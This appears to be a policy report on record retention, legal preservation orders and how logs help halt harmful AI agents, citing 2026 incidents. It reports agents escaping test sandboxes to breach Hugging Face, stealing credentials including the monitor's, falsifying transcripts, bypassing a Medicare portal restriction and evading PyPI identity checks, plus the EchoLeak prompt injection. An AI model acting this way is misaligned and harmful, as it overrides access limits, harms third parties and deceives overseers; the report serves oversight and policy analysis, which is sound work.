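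Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, favour a version of this compromise in which developers and operators store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs them. Anthropic did something similar at the time, keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues also suggest a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can buy things through a user's account. That exception would include most shopping agents, so their users would again face something close to blanket retention.

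Ezell and colleagues accept that a thorough investigation may be impossible when an AI company keeps no logs for a business customer, and they suggest strict criteria for which customers can have this arrangement.

### What investigators need to see

How long records are kept matters less if they leave out what investigators need. Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of cause: flaws in the agent's design, problems in its surroundings (such as a malicious web page), and errors in how it handled the task. To check for these, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools the agent used.

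Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe what could happen but not exactly why Copilot followed the instructions. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the prompts that passed between its components, a history of changes to Microsoft's defences, and the model's reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working through a task. However, a reasoning trace does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

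Investigators who want to rerun an incident need the same version of the model, the same settings and the state of each tool. For a shopping agent, that state includes what was in the basket before and after the agent acted.

The developer or operator holds most of this information. A CDN or card issuer can help show where an agent went and what it paid, but rarely why. That is a serious gap if an honest user's agent files false refund claims by mistake, because the operator's log may be the only record showing that the user never asked for them. In the refund fraud, the operator is the suspect, so the best source for the agent's instructions is the compute provider's disk snapshot.

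Ezell and colleagues propose including only redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as being at an early stage. This weakens the case for storing everyone's complete logs in the hope that analysts will later find a use for them.

### A procedure from trigger to deletion

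If records are kept only briefly unless they are frozen, access to the records of the refund fraud could work as follows. The division of powers broadly matches the EU's rules on electronic evidence.

1. Three shops report 60 refund claims for parcels that their couriers' records show as delivered. A prosecutor decides whether this report is a sufficient trigger.
2. The prosecutor orders the CDN to preserve its logs of the 60 orders, and the card issuer to preserve its records of the cards. The companies copy these records to separate storage, but investigators cannot read them yet.
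3. The prosecutor approves a limited query. The CDN supplies the network addresses behind the orders, and the compute provider searches for the customers who rented machines at those addresses at those times. It returns only the matching accounts.
4. A judge decides whether to release more revealing records, such as the disk snapshot. The judge checks that the offence is serious enough and limits the release to the matching accounts and the relevant weeks.
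5. The prosecutor notifies the people whose records the companies released. If this would help the fraudster destroy evidence, the prosecutor can delay his notice but must record the reason.
6. The companies delete the frozen copies when the preservation order ends. The court decides when the police must delete the released records, normally after the trial and any appeal.

The middle steps may have to be repeated. The first answers might reveal the second compute provider only on day 50, when that provider may no longer have its logs of the early orders. The prosecutor should send a preservation order as soon as a new company is identified, and then ask for permission to read its records.

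A narrowly worded query can also match many people. If the fraudster used a VPN, a search for everyone who shared his network address could return thousands. The judge or prosecutor could set a maximum number of matches, above which the company returns nothing and the investigators have to narrow the search. Encryption that several parties must unlock together, and tamper-evident logs, could enforce parts of the procedure.

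### Preservation and emergency disclosure under existing law

Investigators already have legal powers for several of these steps, but the powers do not cover all intermediaries equally.

Article 16 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires member countries to have a way to get specified computer data preserved quickly. If a country uses preservation orders for this, each order can last up to 90 days, and the country may allow renewals. Under Article 17, if several companies carried a communication, the authorities must be able to quickly obtain enough traffic data to identify each one. The treaty works through national law and is not limited to one type of company.

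Section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code lets a government body request the preservation of a provider's records without going to a judge. The provider must keep the existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. Investigators then need a subpoena, court order or warrant to read the records, depending on the data.

An emergency exception in Section 2702 lets a provider give the government records, including the content of messages, if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider may also refuse. Both sections apply to companies that offer electronic communications, or computer storage and processing, to the public, and were not written for card issuers. A separate financial privacy law covers banks and lets federal agencies obtain records in an emergency that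 threatens injury or serious property damage.

Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation has gone further by letting authorities in one member state send binding preservation and production orders directly to a provider's representative in another (Judge-Raza, 2026, *EU e-Evidence*). The regulation applies in every member state except Denmark (bijzonderstrafrecht.nl, *European Preservation and Production Orders*). The table compares the regulation with the older powers.

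| Legal tool | Who decides | Time limit | Compute provider | CDN | Card issuer or bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation order under the Budapest Convention | The authority that national law chooses | Up to 90 days, renewable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US preservation request | A government body, without a judge | 90 days, plus 90 on renewal | Yes | Probably | Usually not |
| US emergency disclosure under section 2702 | The provider | None | Yes | Probably | Usually not |
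| EU preservation order | A judge or prosecutor | 60 days, plus 30 on extension | Yes | Probably | No |
| EU production order | A prosecutor for identity data; a judge for other data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Yes | Probably | No |

The EU regulation does not name CDNs, so it is uncertain whether it covers them. It covers services that store or process data for users, if storage is a defining part of the service, and domain name and IP numbering services. Mondaq's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026), a guide to the Swedish rules, includes providers of technical infrastructure for the internet in the second group. Many CDNs also sell domain registration or hosting, so the regulation would cover at least those services.

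The regulation excludes financial services. A French prosecutor who wants records from a Lithuanian card issuer would have to use another procedure, such as a European Investigation Order. Lithuanian authorities would normally have 30 days to accept the order and 90 more to carry it out, so the compute provider might answer months before the issuer does.

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* reproduces the regulation's articles, which let prosecutors order data to be preserved, or request a customer's identity, for any criminal offence. For content and most traffic data, investigators need a judge's approval, and the offence must either carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes some computer crimes and payment frauds. Ordinary fraud often meets the three-year threshold. In Germany, for example, it carries up to five years.

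A production order must normally go to the company that decides how the data is used, rather than to one that only stores it. For an agent service, that usually means asking the operator before its compute provider, or the shop before its CDN. The order can go to the company that stores the data if following this rule could harm the investigation, for example when the operator is the refund fraudster himself.

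The eight-hour deadline applies only to an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, or to critical infrastructure on which people's safety depends. The refund fraud does not qualify, so investigators would wait up to ten days. In such an emergency, police can request identity data, or ask for data to be preserved, before a prosecutor or judge has approved the request, if national law allows this in domestic cases. They must then seek approval within 48 hours and delete the data if they do not get it.

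Suspects can also request these orders through their own country's procedures. Someone whose agent made a purchase against instructions could ask the authorities to preserve the log that proves it. Providers have fewer rights. They can point out errors or conflicts with press freedom, but according to *E-Evidence Regulation in Force* (Loksa, 2026), they generally have no independent remedy against an order and risk fines of up to 2 percent of worldwide turnover.

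The regulation covers only data that a provider has stored when the order arrives, so it cannot help if the records no longer exist. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)225* states that the original proposal creates no general duty to retain data and does not authorise interception.

### Why the EU's top court rejected general retention

A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep metadata about all their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014).

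The directive did not allow companies to retain the content of communications, but the court found that metadata alone could reveal people's habits, movements and social relationships. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. It objected mainly that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime. The directive also set no clear limits on access, did not require a court or independent body to approve access in advance, and offered too little protection against abuse.

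In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court applied the same reasoning to national laws. Governments could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, but they could require targeted retention, for example of data about people with a link to serious crime.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) added several exceptions. A government facing a serious and genuine threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review. To fight serious crime, governments may require companies to keep the IP addresses from which people connect, or to preserve data they already hold. To fight crime in general, they may require companies to keep data about users' civil identity. A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, allowed general retention of IP addresses for ordinary offences, provided that companies store them separately from other data and nobody can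 use them to draw precise conclusions about people's private lives.

A law that required every CDN and compute provider to log all agent activity would probably fail these tests. Agents' logs can include prompts, messages and web pages, which are more revealing than the metadata covered by the 2006 directive. The 2020 judgment also rejected general retention of personal data by hosting providers, so a government could not avoid the case law by regulating hosting companies instead of telephone companies.

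A narrower law would have better prospects. It could require companies to keep connection addresses and customer identities for a limited time and to preserve other records after an incident. Even with these few records, investigators could trace the fraudulent orders to an account at the compute provider.

These judgments limit what governments can require. EU data protection law covers the logs a company keeps for its own security. The company must have a legitimate purpose for keeping personal data and may keep it only as long as necessary for that purpose.

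### Logging and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically. The systems' providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. According to a July 2026 report by National Law Review, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

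When a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must normally report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

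The act has no separate category for agents, and an ordinary shopping agent is not high-risk. The act's logging duties apply to AI systems rather than the infrastructure they use, so a CDN that only relays an agent's requests has no duty under the act to log them.

### American bills to stop dangerous systems

Two American bills would let officials stop AI systems. To use this power, officials would need to know when something has gone wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House in July, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering an AI system to others, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

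These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off users' access or suspend a particular account. The Secretary could order these steps after a defined incident, such as an AI system interfering with its own shutdown or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The company would then have to preserve the model and its telemetry (technical data the system records about its operation) and notify users where practicable. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill does not limit how long the company must keep the telemetry.

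The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

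Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act specifically requires compute providers, CDNs or payment companies to preserve or disclose records about agents. A large cloud company could fall under the AI Kill Switch Act if it sold access to a covered model, but not merely because it rented machines to an agent's operator. That bill lets the Secretary demand documents by subpoena and does not expressly limit this power to the companies it regulates. The Secretary might therefore try to subpoena a CDN's logs, but could get them only if the CDN still had them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply only to developers.

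Like the Remote Access Security Act, both bills will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass them. Lieu plans to push for his bill again, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to include broader incident reporting and may proceed without Obernolte.

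### Choosing a trigger

The bills also show how hard it is to define an incident. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretence that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, which resembles the refund fraud. But the definition only covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so thousands of small thefts at different shops might never count.

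High thresholds miss slow harms in particular. An agent that took $2 a month from each of 100,000 people would steal $200,000 a month and need more than 40 years to reach the $100 million threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act. No victim would have much reason to complain, so the records could disappear long before anyone added up the losses.

The same bill also defines some incidents without requiring a minimum harm, and these definitions are much broader. They include an AI system concealing an "intention" from a monitoring mechanism or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Officials could apply this language to many ordinary malfunctions, although any order would have to be proportionate. The bill excludes structured testing, so there could be a dispute over whether it covers a case like that of July 2026, when agents under test escaped into other companies' systems.

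Emergency powers can become a routine way to get records, even when "emergency" is narrowly defined. In 2007 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had sent telephone companies more than 700 letters demanding records because of "exigent circumstances". Many of the letters did not concern emergencies, and in many the FBI promised subpoenas that nobody had requested. The companies could not easily check these claims, and no judge saw the letters before they were sent.

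Criminals have also forged emergency requests. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses to hackers posing as police. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send such requests to American companies. A message from a real police address looks genuine, and an employee who believes someone may die has little time to investigate. More detailed agent records would make such fraud more profitable.

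The EU's eight-hour deadline could add to the pressure, since a provider that misses it without an accepted reason risks a fine. The regulation requires signed certificates and provides for a secure system to exchange them, which should make forgery harder than it is by email. But a criminal who took over an official's account in that system could still send a convincing order, so a provider would be wise to confirm unusual requests through a contact it already knows.

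The law could set stricter requirements for more intrusive steps. A complaint from a few shops could be enough to freeze specified records for 60 days, because a mistaken freeze exposes little if nobody can read the copies. Identifying a customer could require a prosecutor's approval, and reading content could require a judge's. To cover harms that build up slowly, the law could count related complaints over several months instead of requiring one large loss. An independent body could check how often freezes led to a justified request for access, and investigate agencies that froze records routinely.

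## How much halting capacity the records buy

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a useful test of how much records help to halt an agent, because both the agents' operator and the victim kept extensive logs and later published their findings.

### The Hugging Face break-in, from first alert to shutdown

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software, when some of the agents escaped their closed environment. The table lists the efforts to detect, contain and attribute what they did. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and times are in UTC.

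| Date in 2026 | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Detection | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Detection | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Containment | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal software store. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
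| 11 July | None | Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers |
| About 13 July | Detection and containment | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the agents out |
| 16 July | None | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | None | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
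| 19 July, 12:03 | Detection | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Containment | OpenAI's staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Attribution | The two companies found matching evidence, and OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely |
| 25 July | Containment | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
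| 29 July | Containment | OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same model family |

OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. The staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it, and controlled the machines. More records would probably not have changed their decision, but a clear rule about when to stop a test might have. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) lists this alert among several that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It now plans to define what behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause.

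Hugging Face detected the attack using its own data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. By then the agents had carried out most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that about 70 percent occurred by the end of Saturday, 11 July. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

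The attack may also have weakened for a reason unrelated to its detection. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and activity then declined. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does not know why so many ended then. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and transcripts at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

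The events of 19 July show how long a halt can take even when one company operates the agents, owns the machines and holds the logs. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. In that time agents read 956 stored passwords and keys in OpenAI's systems, including some for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. One agent finished its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. Staff then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and finding the last version of the model took another ten days.

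OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left in an account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the connection on 21 July.

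### What identifiers and logs at other companies would have changed

The agents attacked Hugging Face partly from a machine at Modal, a cloud company that runs its customers' code. Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reports that one of Modal's customers had left a service open, which let anyone on the internet run code on it. Modal says the agents did not breach its own platform.

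A know-your-customer check would not have identified the attacker here, because Modal's account records would have led to the customer whose machine the agents had taken over. Records for the outside storage account would also have led to its owner, since the agents logged in with a password leaked online. OpenAI said its agents had broken into four accounts at four services, and at each one an investigator who trusted the account name would have started with the wrong person.

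Activity logs were much more useful. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it reconstructed the attack. Investigators recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine the agents had used, probably the one at Modal, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. Without that machine's logs, Hugging Face would have known much less about what the agents did before they reached its servers.

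Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI sooner if the agents' requests had carried a signature. OpenAI would have had to add it where traffic leaves its network, because the agents were using a route OpenAI had not intended and their own software could not have guaranteed a signature. Even then, Hugging Face would have received many requests without the signature, because the agents passed them through other services, including a public tool for testing web requests and another that takes pictures of web pages. But the first outside machine could have logged the signature, and investigators would have found it there when they traced the requests back.

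If those logs had included a signature, Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI around 13 July, before OpenAI called on 20 July. The agents had already left Hugging Face's systems by then, so earlier contact would mainly have helped OpenAI, which could have stopped its tests before agents broke into its own cloud systems on 19 July.

To halt the agents earlier, someone would have had to react to the signature as it arrived. When the identifier of a test agent that should have no internet access appears on an outside website, it shows that the agent has access. If the first company to receive a request with such an identifier on 9 July had automatically alerted OpenAI, OpenAI would have had two days to act before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face. No such arrangement existed, and its staff might have dismissed the alert, as they did on 27 June.

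Two simpler measures would have made the attack harder without identifying any agent. Modal's customer could have required a password, and Hugging Face could have searched its own site for leaked credentials. The agents found 14 working credentials in a public dataset there. Both measures would also help against human attackers.

Logs held by outside companies are also valuable because agents may tamper with their own logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined to make it look as if they had run a different command, though all the falsifications it found were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its automated graders and monitors see. Either way, an agent would find it harder to alter a CDN's or compute provider's records as well as its own.

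### How long other incidents went unnoticed

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within about two days, but the victims in several other cases never noticed. The table gives the delay between the first known harmful action and its discovery.

| Case | First known action | Delay until discovery | Who noticed | What stopped the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | About 2 days; 9 days until the link to OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's containment, after many test runs had ended |
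| Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic | One model stopped itself; a software registry removed another's malicious package; a third model carried on |
| Google's Gemini test | May 2026 | About 2 to 3 months | Apparently the testing company, Irregular | The model stopped itself |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 54 days; 84 days until OpenAI told the government | OpenAI | No known intervention |
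| Espionage campaign using Claude | Unclear; Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 | Unclear | Anthropic | Anthropic closed the accounts |

Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified the incidents by the next day. In six runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told to attack a fictional target and wrongly told that they had no internet access. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

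The three Claude models behaved differently. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software, because it had convinced itself that the registry was part of the simulation. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had run it.

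Identity and payment checks delayed Mythos 5's attack, but it got around them through one lenient provider. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, a phone number to get the email address, and money to get the number. It tried several ways to get the money and failed, but eventually found a free email provider that let it register without a number.

Google's case came to light through Irregular, the company that ran the tests for both Google and Anthropic. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Irregular informed all affected labs in late July. Anthropic had told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, so Anthropic's review probably led to the discovery at Google. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used published credentials in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time.

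The three companies learned of Gemini's intrusions, but the public did not until September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* says Google confirmed them after a Wall Street Journal report. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google considered an announcement unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. Yet OpenAI's announcement in July had prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases.

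In Australia, much of the delay came after the incident was discovered. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a government portal for Medicare statistics denied it access. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files. Officials do not believe it reached any personal medical information.

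TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing other misbehaviour by its models. It told the Australian agency on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Five days later the agency informed the national cybersecurity authority. OpenAI therefore held the evidence for a month before anyone in Australia could use it. According to NDTV Profit's *'Utterly Unacceptable'*, an inquiry will examine how security teams missed the intrusion.

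The espionage campaign is the only case in the table in which the people directing the agents meant to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic could observe the activity and close the group's accounts because it hosted the model. It closed the accounts over about ten days, as it identified them.

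These cases do not show the typical delay for harmful agents in general. In most of them, an AI company was testing its own models, kept the transcripts and had a reason to search them. The cases also leave out undiscovered incidents, which probably include many agents whose operators keep no logs or have something to hide.

### An invented example of three layers of control

The real cases are too few to show how often compute providers, CDNs and payment companies could stop a harmful agent. An invented example can at least show how the chances combine. At each of these layers:

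chance of a stop = coverage × detection × attribution × action in time

Coverage is the share of harmful agents that pass through a participating company. The other factors are the chances that the company notices the harm, finds the right agent or account, and responds in time. All the numbers in the table are made up.

| Layer | Coverage | Detection | Attribution | Action in time | Chance of a stop |
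|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.216 |
| CDNs | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.076 |
| Payment companies | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.108 |

Each number for compute providers is at least one half, but combined they give only a 22 percent chance of stopping an agent. The chance is about 8 percent for content delivery networks and about 11 percent for payment companies.

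If the three layers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.784 × 0.924 × 0.892, or about 65 percent, which leaves a 35 percent chance that at least one stops the agent. Without the compute providers, which is roughly the situation when an agent runs on its operator's own computer, the chance of stopping it falls to about 18 percent.

The layers are unlikely to be independent, because the same precautions can defeat several of them. A fraudster with a convincing stolen identity can use it to rent a machine and open a card account. If he also keeps his orders few and ordinary, the CDN and the card issuer have little to notice. Suppose a third of harmful agents are invisible at every layer, and the others are easier to catch, so that each layer's average stays the same. The combined chance then falls from 35 to 33 percent. In the worst case, the CDNs and payment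 companies stop only agents that the compute providers would have stopped anyway, and the combined chance is 22 percent.

In the same example, if better identifiers made attribution perfect at all three layers and nothing else changed, the combined chance would rise from 35 to 40 percent, again assuming independence. If detection rose to 90 percent at each layer instead, the combined chance would reach 56 percent. Improving attribution has less effect because the example assumes companies are already fairly good at it once they know what to look for. Identifiers would matter more where attribution is poor, as it was between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

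All these figures are for a single running agent. If the refund fraudster has one copy at each of two compute providers, and each provider independently has a 22 percent chance of stopping its copy, the chance that both succeed is about 5 percent.

### False alarms

A company could try to raise its detection rate by flagging more activity, but it would also flag more innocent users. In another invented example, a CDN checks 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99 percent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

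The detector finds 99 of the harmful sessions but also flags about 10,000 innocent ones. If the CDN blocks every flagged session, it interrupts about a hundred innocent users for each harmful agent it stops. If employees first spend ten minutes checking each flagged session, the checks take about 1,700 hours, and most of the harmful agents will have finished before anyone looks at them.

A second check would help if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose it correctly confirms 90 percent of the harmful sessions flagged and wrongly confirms 1 percent of the innocent ones. The CDN would be left with 89 harmful sessions and about 100 innocent ones, which staff could review in a few days. But the second check needs new information, such as what the user typed or what a card issuer knows about the account, so more reliable alarms may require more intrusive records.

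Harmful runs were also rare in Anthropic's review, at six in 141,006. A detector with the same 0.1 percent error rate would have wrongly flagged about 141 of those runs. A company can examine that many individually when it has the complete transcripts and the tests are over. A CDN would have to judge strangers' sessions while they are still in progress, usually with much less information.

### The case for keeping records

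Attribution lets a victim ask the operator to step in. Hugging Face had contained the attack by about 13 July, but six days later OpenAI's agents were still breaking into other systems. Once the two companies had compared their evidence, OpenAI could block the test, shut down the models and look for related versions. Nobody else could have done all of this. OpenAI learned the full extent of the problem only because both companies had kept records.

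Records also help investigators connect accounts that seem unrelated. The storage account that the agents had borrowed appeared in both companies' investigations, and credentials in its files confirmed the link. Similar links could expose the refund fraudster's other accounts.

Stored transcripts revealed harm that the victims had missed. Without them, two of the organisations that Claude broke into might never have learned that someone else had their passwords. Anthropic would also have had no reason to correct the setting that gave its test machines internet access, and more break-ins could have followed. Halting capacity includes preventing future incidents, so an investigation that comes too late to stop one incident can still add to it.

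Finally, operators who expect investigators to identify them have a reason to be careful. A company with customers, investors and a fixed address cannot easily escape legal consequences. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and attorneys general in other states have asked the company to preserve documents, according to Sabin. The Australian inquiry will consider legal action.

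### The case against relying on them to stop agents

In July, Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker was using a hosted model or one that anyone can download. If the attacker had been running a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody would have contacted Hugging Face on 20 July with matching credentials. The investigators would have had only the same 17,600 actions, a Modal customer who had left a service open, and a storage account that belonged to another victim. Most of the successful attributions in 2026 depended on an operator that kept honest logs and was willing to search them.

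Capable downloadable models are already in use. Hugging Face used one to analyse the attack after the safety filters of commercial models blocked requests containing the attackers' commands. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. No AI company saw the data, and a criminal can get the same privacy from the same kind of model.

The fastest interventions did not depend on knowing who was responsible. PyPI removed the malicious package because of what it contained, and Hugging Face shut out its intruders before it knew whose they were. Some of the models stopped by themselves. Identification came days or months later in each case, so requiring it before every intervention would have slowed the response.

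A disguised agent can also make identity records implicate innocent people. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used other people's accounts throughout, with no apparent plan to frame the owners. A criminal could choose accounts in order to frame their owners, knowing that an automatic system would suspend those owners first.

The evidence from 2026 supports the sceptics on whether records help stop agents quickly. OpenAI had better records on 27 June than any CDN or compute provider could expect to have, but its staff let the test continue. On 19 July, they took more than five hours to begin a shutdown on their own machines. A government that wants agents halted faster would probably gain more by requiring large operators and infrastructure companies to staff an emergency contact day and night, with authority to suspend a test or an account, than by requiring them to keep logs for longer.

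## What the records reveal about the people behind the agents

Longer logs would also cover everyone who uses an agent for ordinary purposes. If an agent does a person's shopping, searching and correspondence, its log is mostly a record of that person's activity. Chan and colleagues raised this problem alongside their 2024 proposals. They added that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of what agents do passes through the company that runs them, and that governments or operators could abuse this to watch people's private lives.

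An agent may also need more personal information than most software. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, describes a hypothetical agent that renews a driving licence. The agent might need the user's calendar, medical records and bank statements, and it would hold this information while moving between services. Encryption protects the data as it crosses the internet, but the agent has to read it in plain text to act on it.

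### One day of a personal agent

Suppose Nora uses an agent that runs on a machine its operator rents just for her. The agent pays with her card. It visits the websites of a clinic, a letting agency, a grocer and a solicitor, which all use the same CDN, and the CDN decrypts their traffic. The table shows what each company could ordinarily log on one Tuesday.

| Time | What the agent does | Compute provider | CDN | Card issuer |
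|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:05 | Reads Nora's email and tells her manager she will be late | The machine contacts a mail service | Nothing | Nothing |
| 07:20 | Books a test for a sexually transmitted infection | The machine contacts the CDN | The clinic's page for that test, and a completed booking | Nora paid the clinic £60 |
| 12:40 | Looks for a one-bedroom flat near her office | The machine contacts the CDN many times | The area, size and price range she searched for | Nothing |
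| 18:10 | Orders groceries | The machine contacts the CDN | The products viewed, and a completed order | Nora paid the grocer £31 |
| 22:30 | Books a meeting with a solicitor | The machine contacts the CDN | The solicitor's page on divorce, and a completed booking | Nora paid the solicitor £90 |

The card issuer knows that Nora paid a clinic, but not what for. The CDN's log shows which test someone booked, but the request came from a machine in a data centre and the log may not contain her name. Anyone with both records could match them by clinic and time, and learn which test Nora booked. The machine's network address would also connect her to the property search, which involved no payment. Together the records suggest that her relationship is ending, which she may not have told anyone.

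If the operator ran thousands of users' agents behind the same few addresses, the CDN could not link Nora's visits this way. It could link them again if the operator gave each user a stable identifier and sent the same one to every site. An identifier that lets a bank block one person guessing passwords, without blocking the agent's other users, could also help a CDN work out what Nora did that day.

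The operator would have the fullest record, including the message to her manager and the instructions behind each booking. Its agent might also reuse that information. In an example from New America, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist, and the assistant later draws on that request, unprompted, while the user applies for disability accommodations.

### How few purchases single out a person

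Companies often remove names before they share or analyse records. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) tested how much protection this gives, using three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one country. The data contained no names or account numbers, only a code for each cardholder and the shop, day and price of each purchase. The shop and day of four randomly chosen purchases were enough to single out 90 percent of the cardholders. Knowing the approximate prices too raised the risk of identification by an average of 22 percent.

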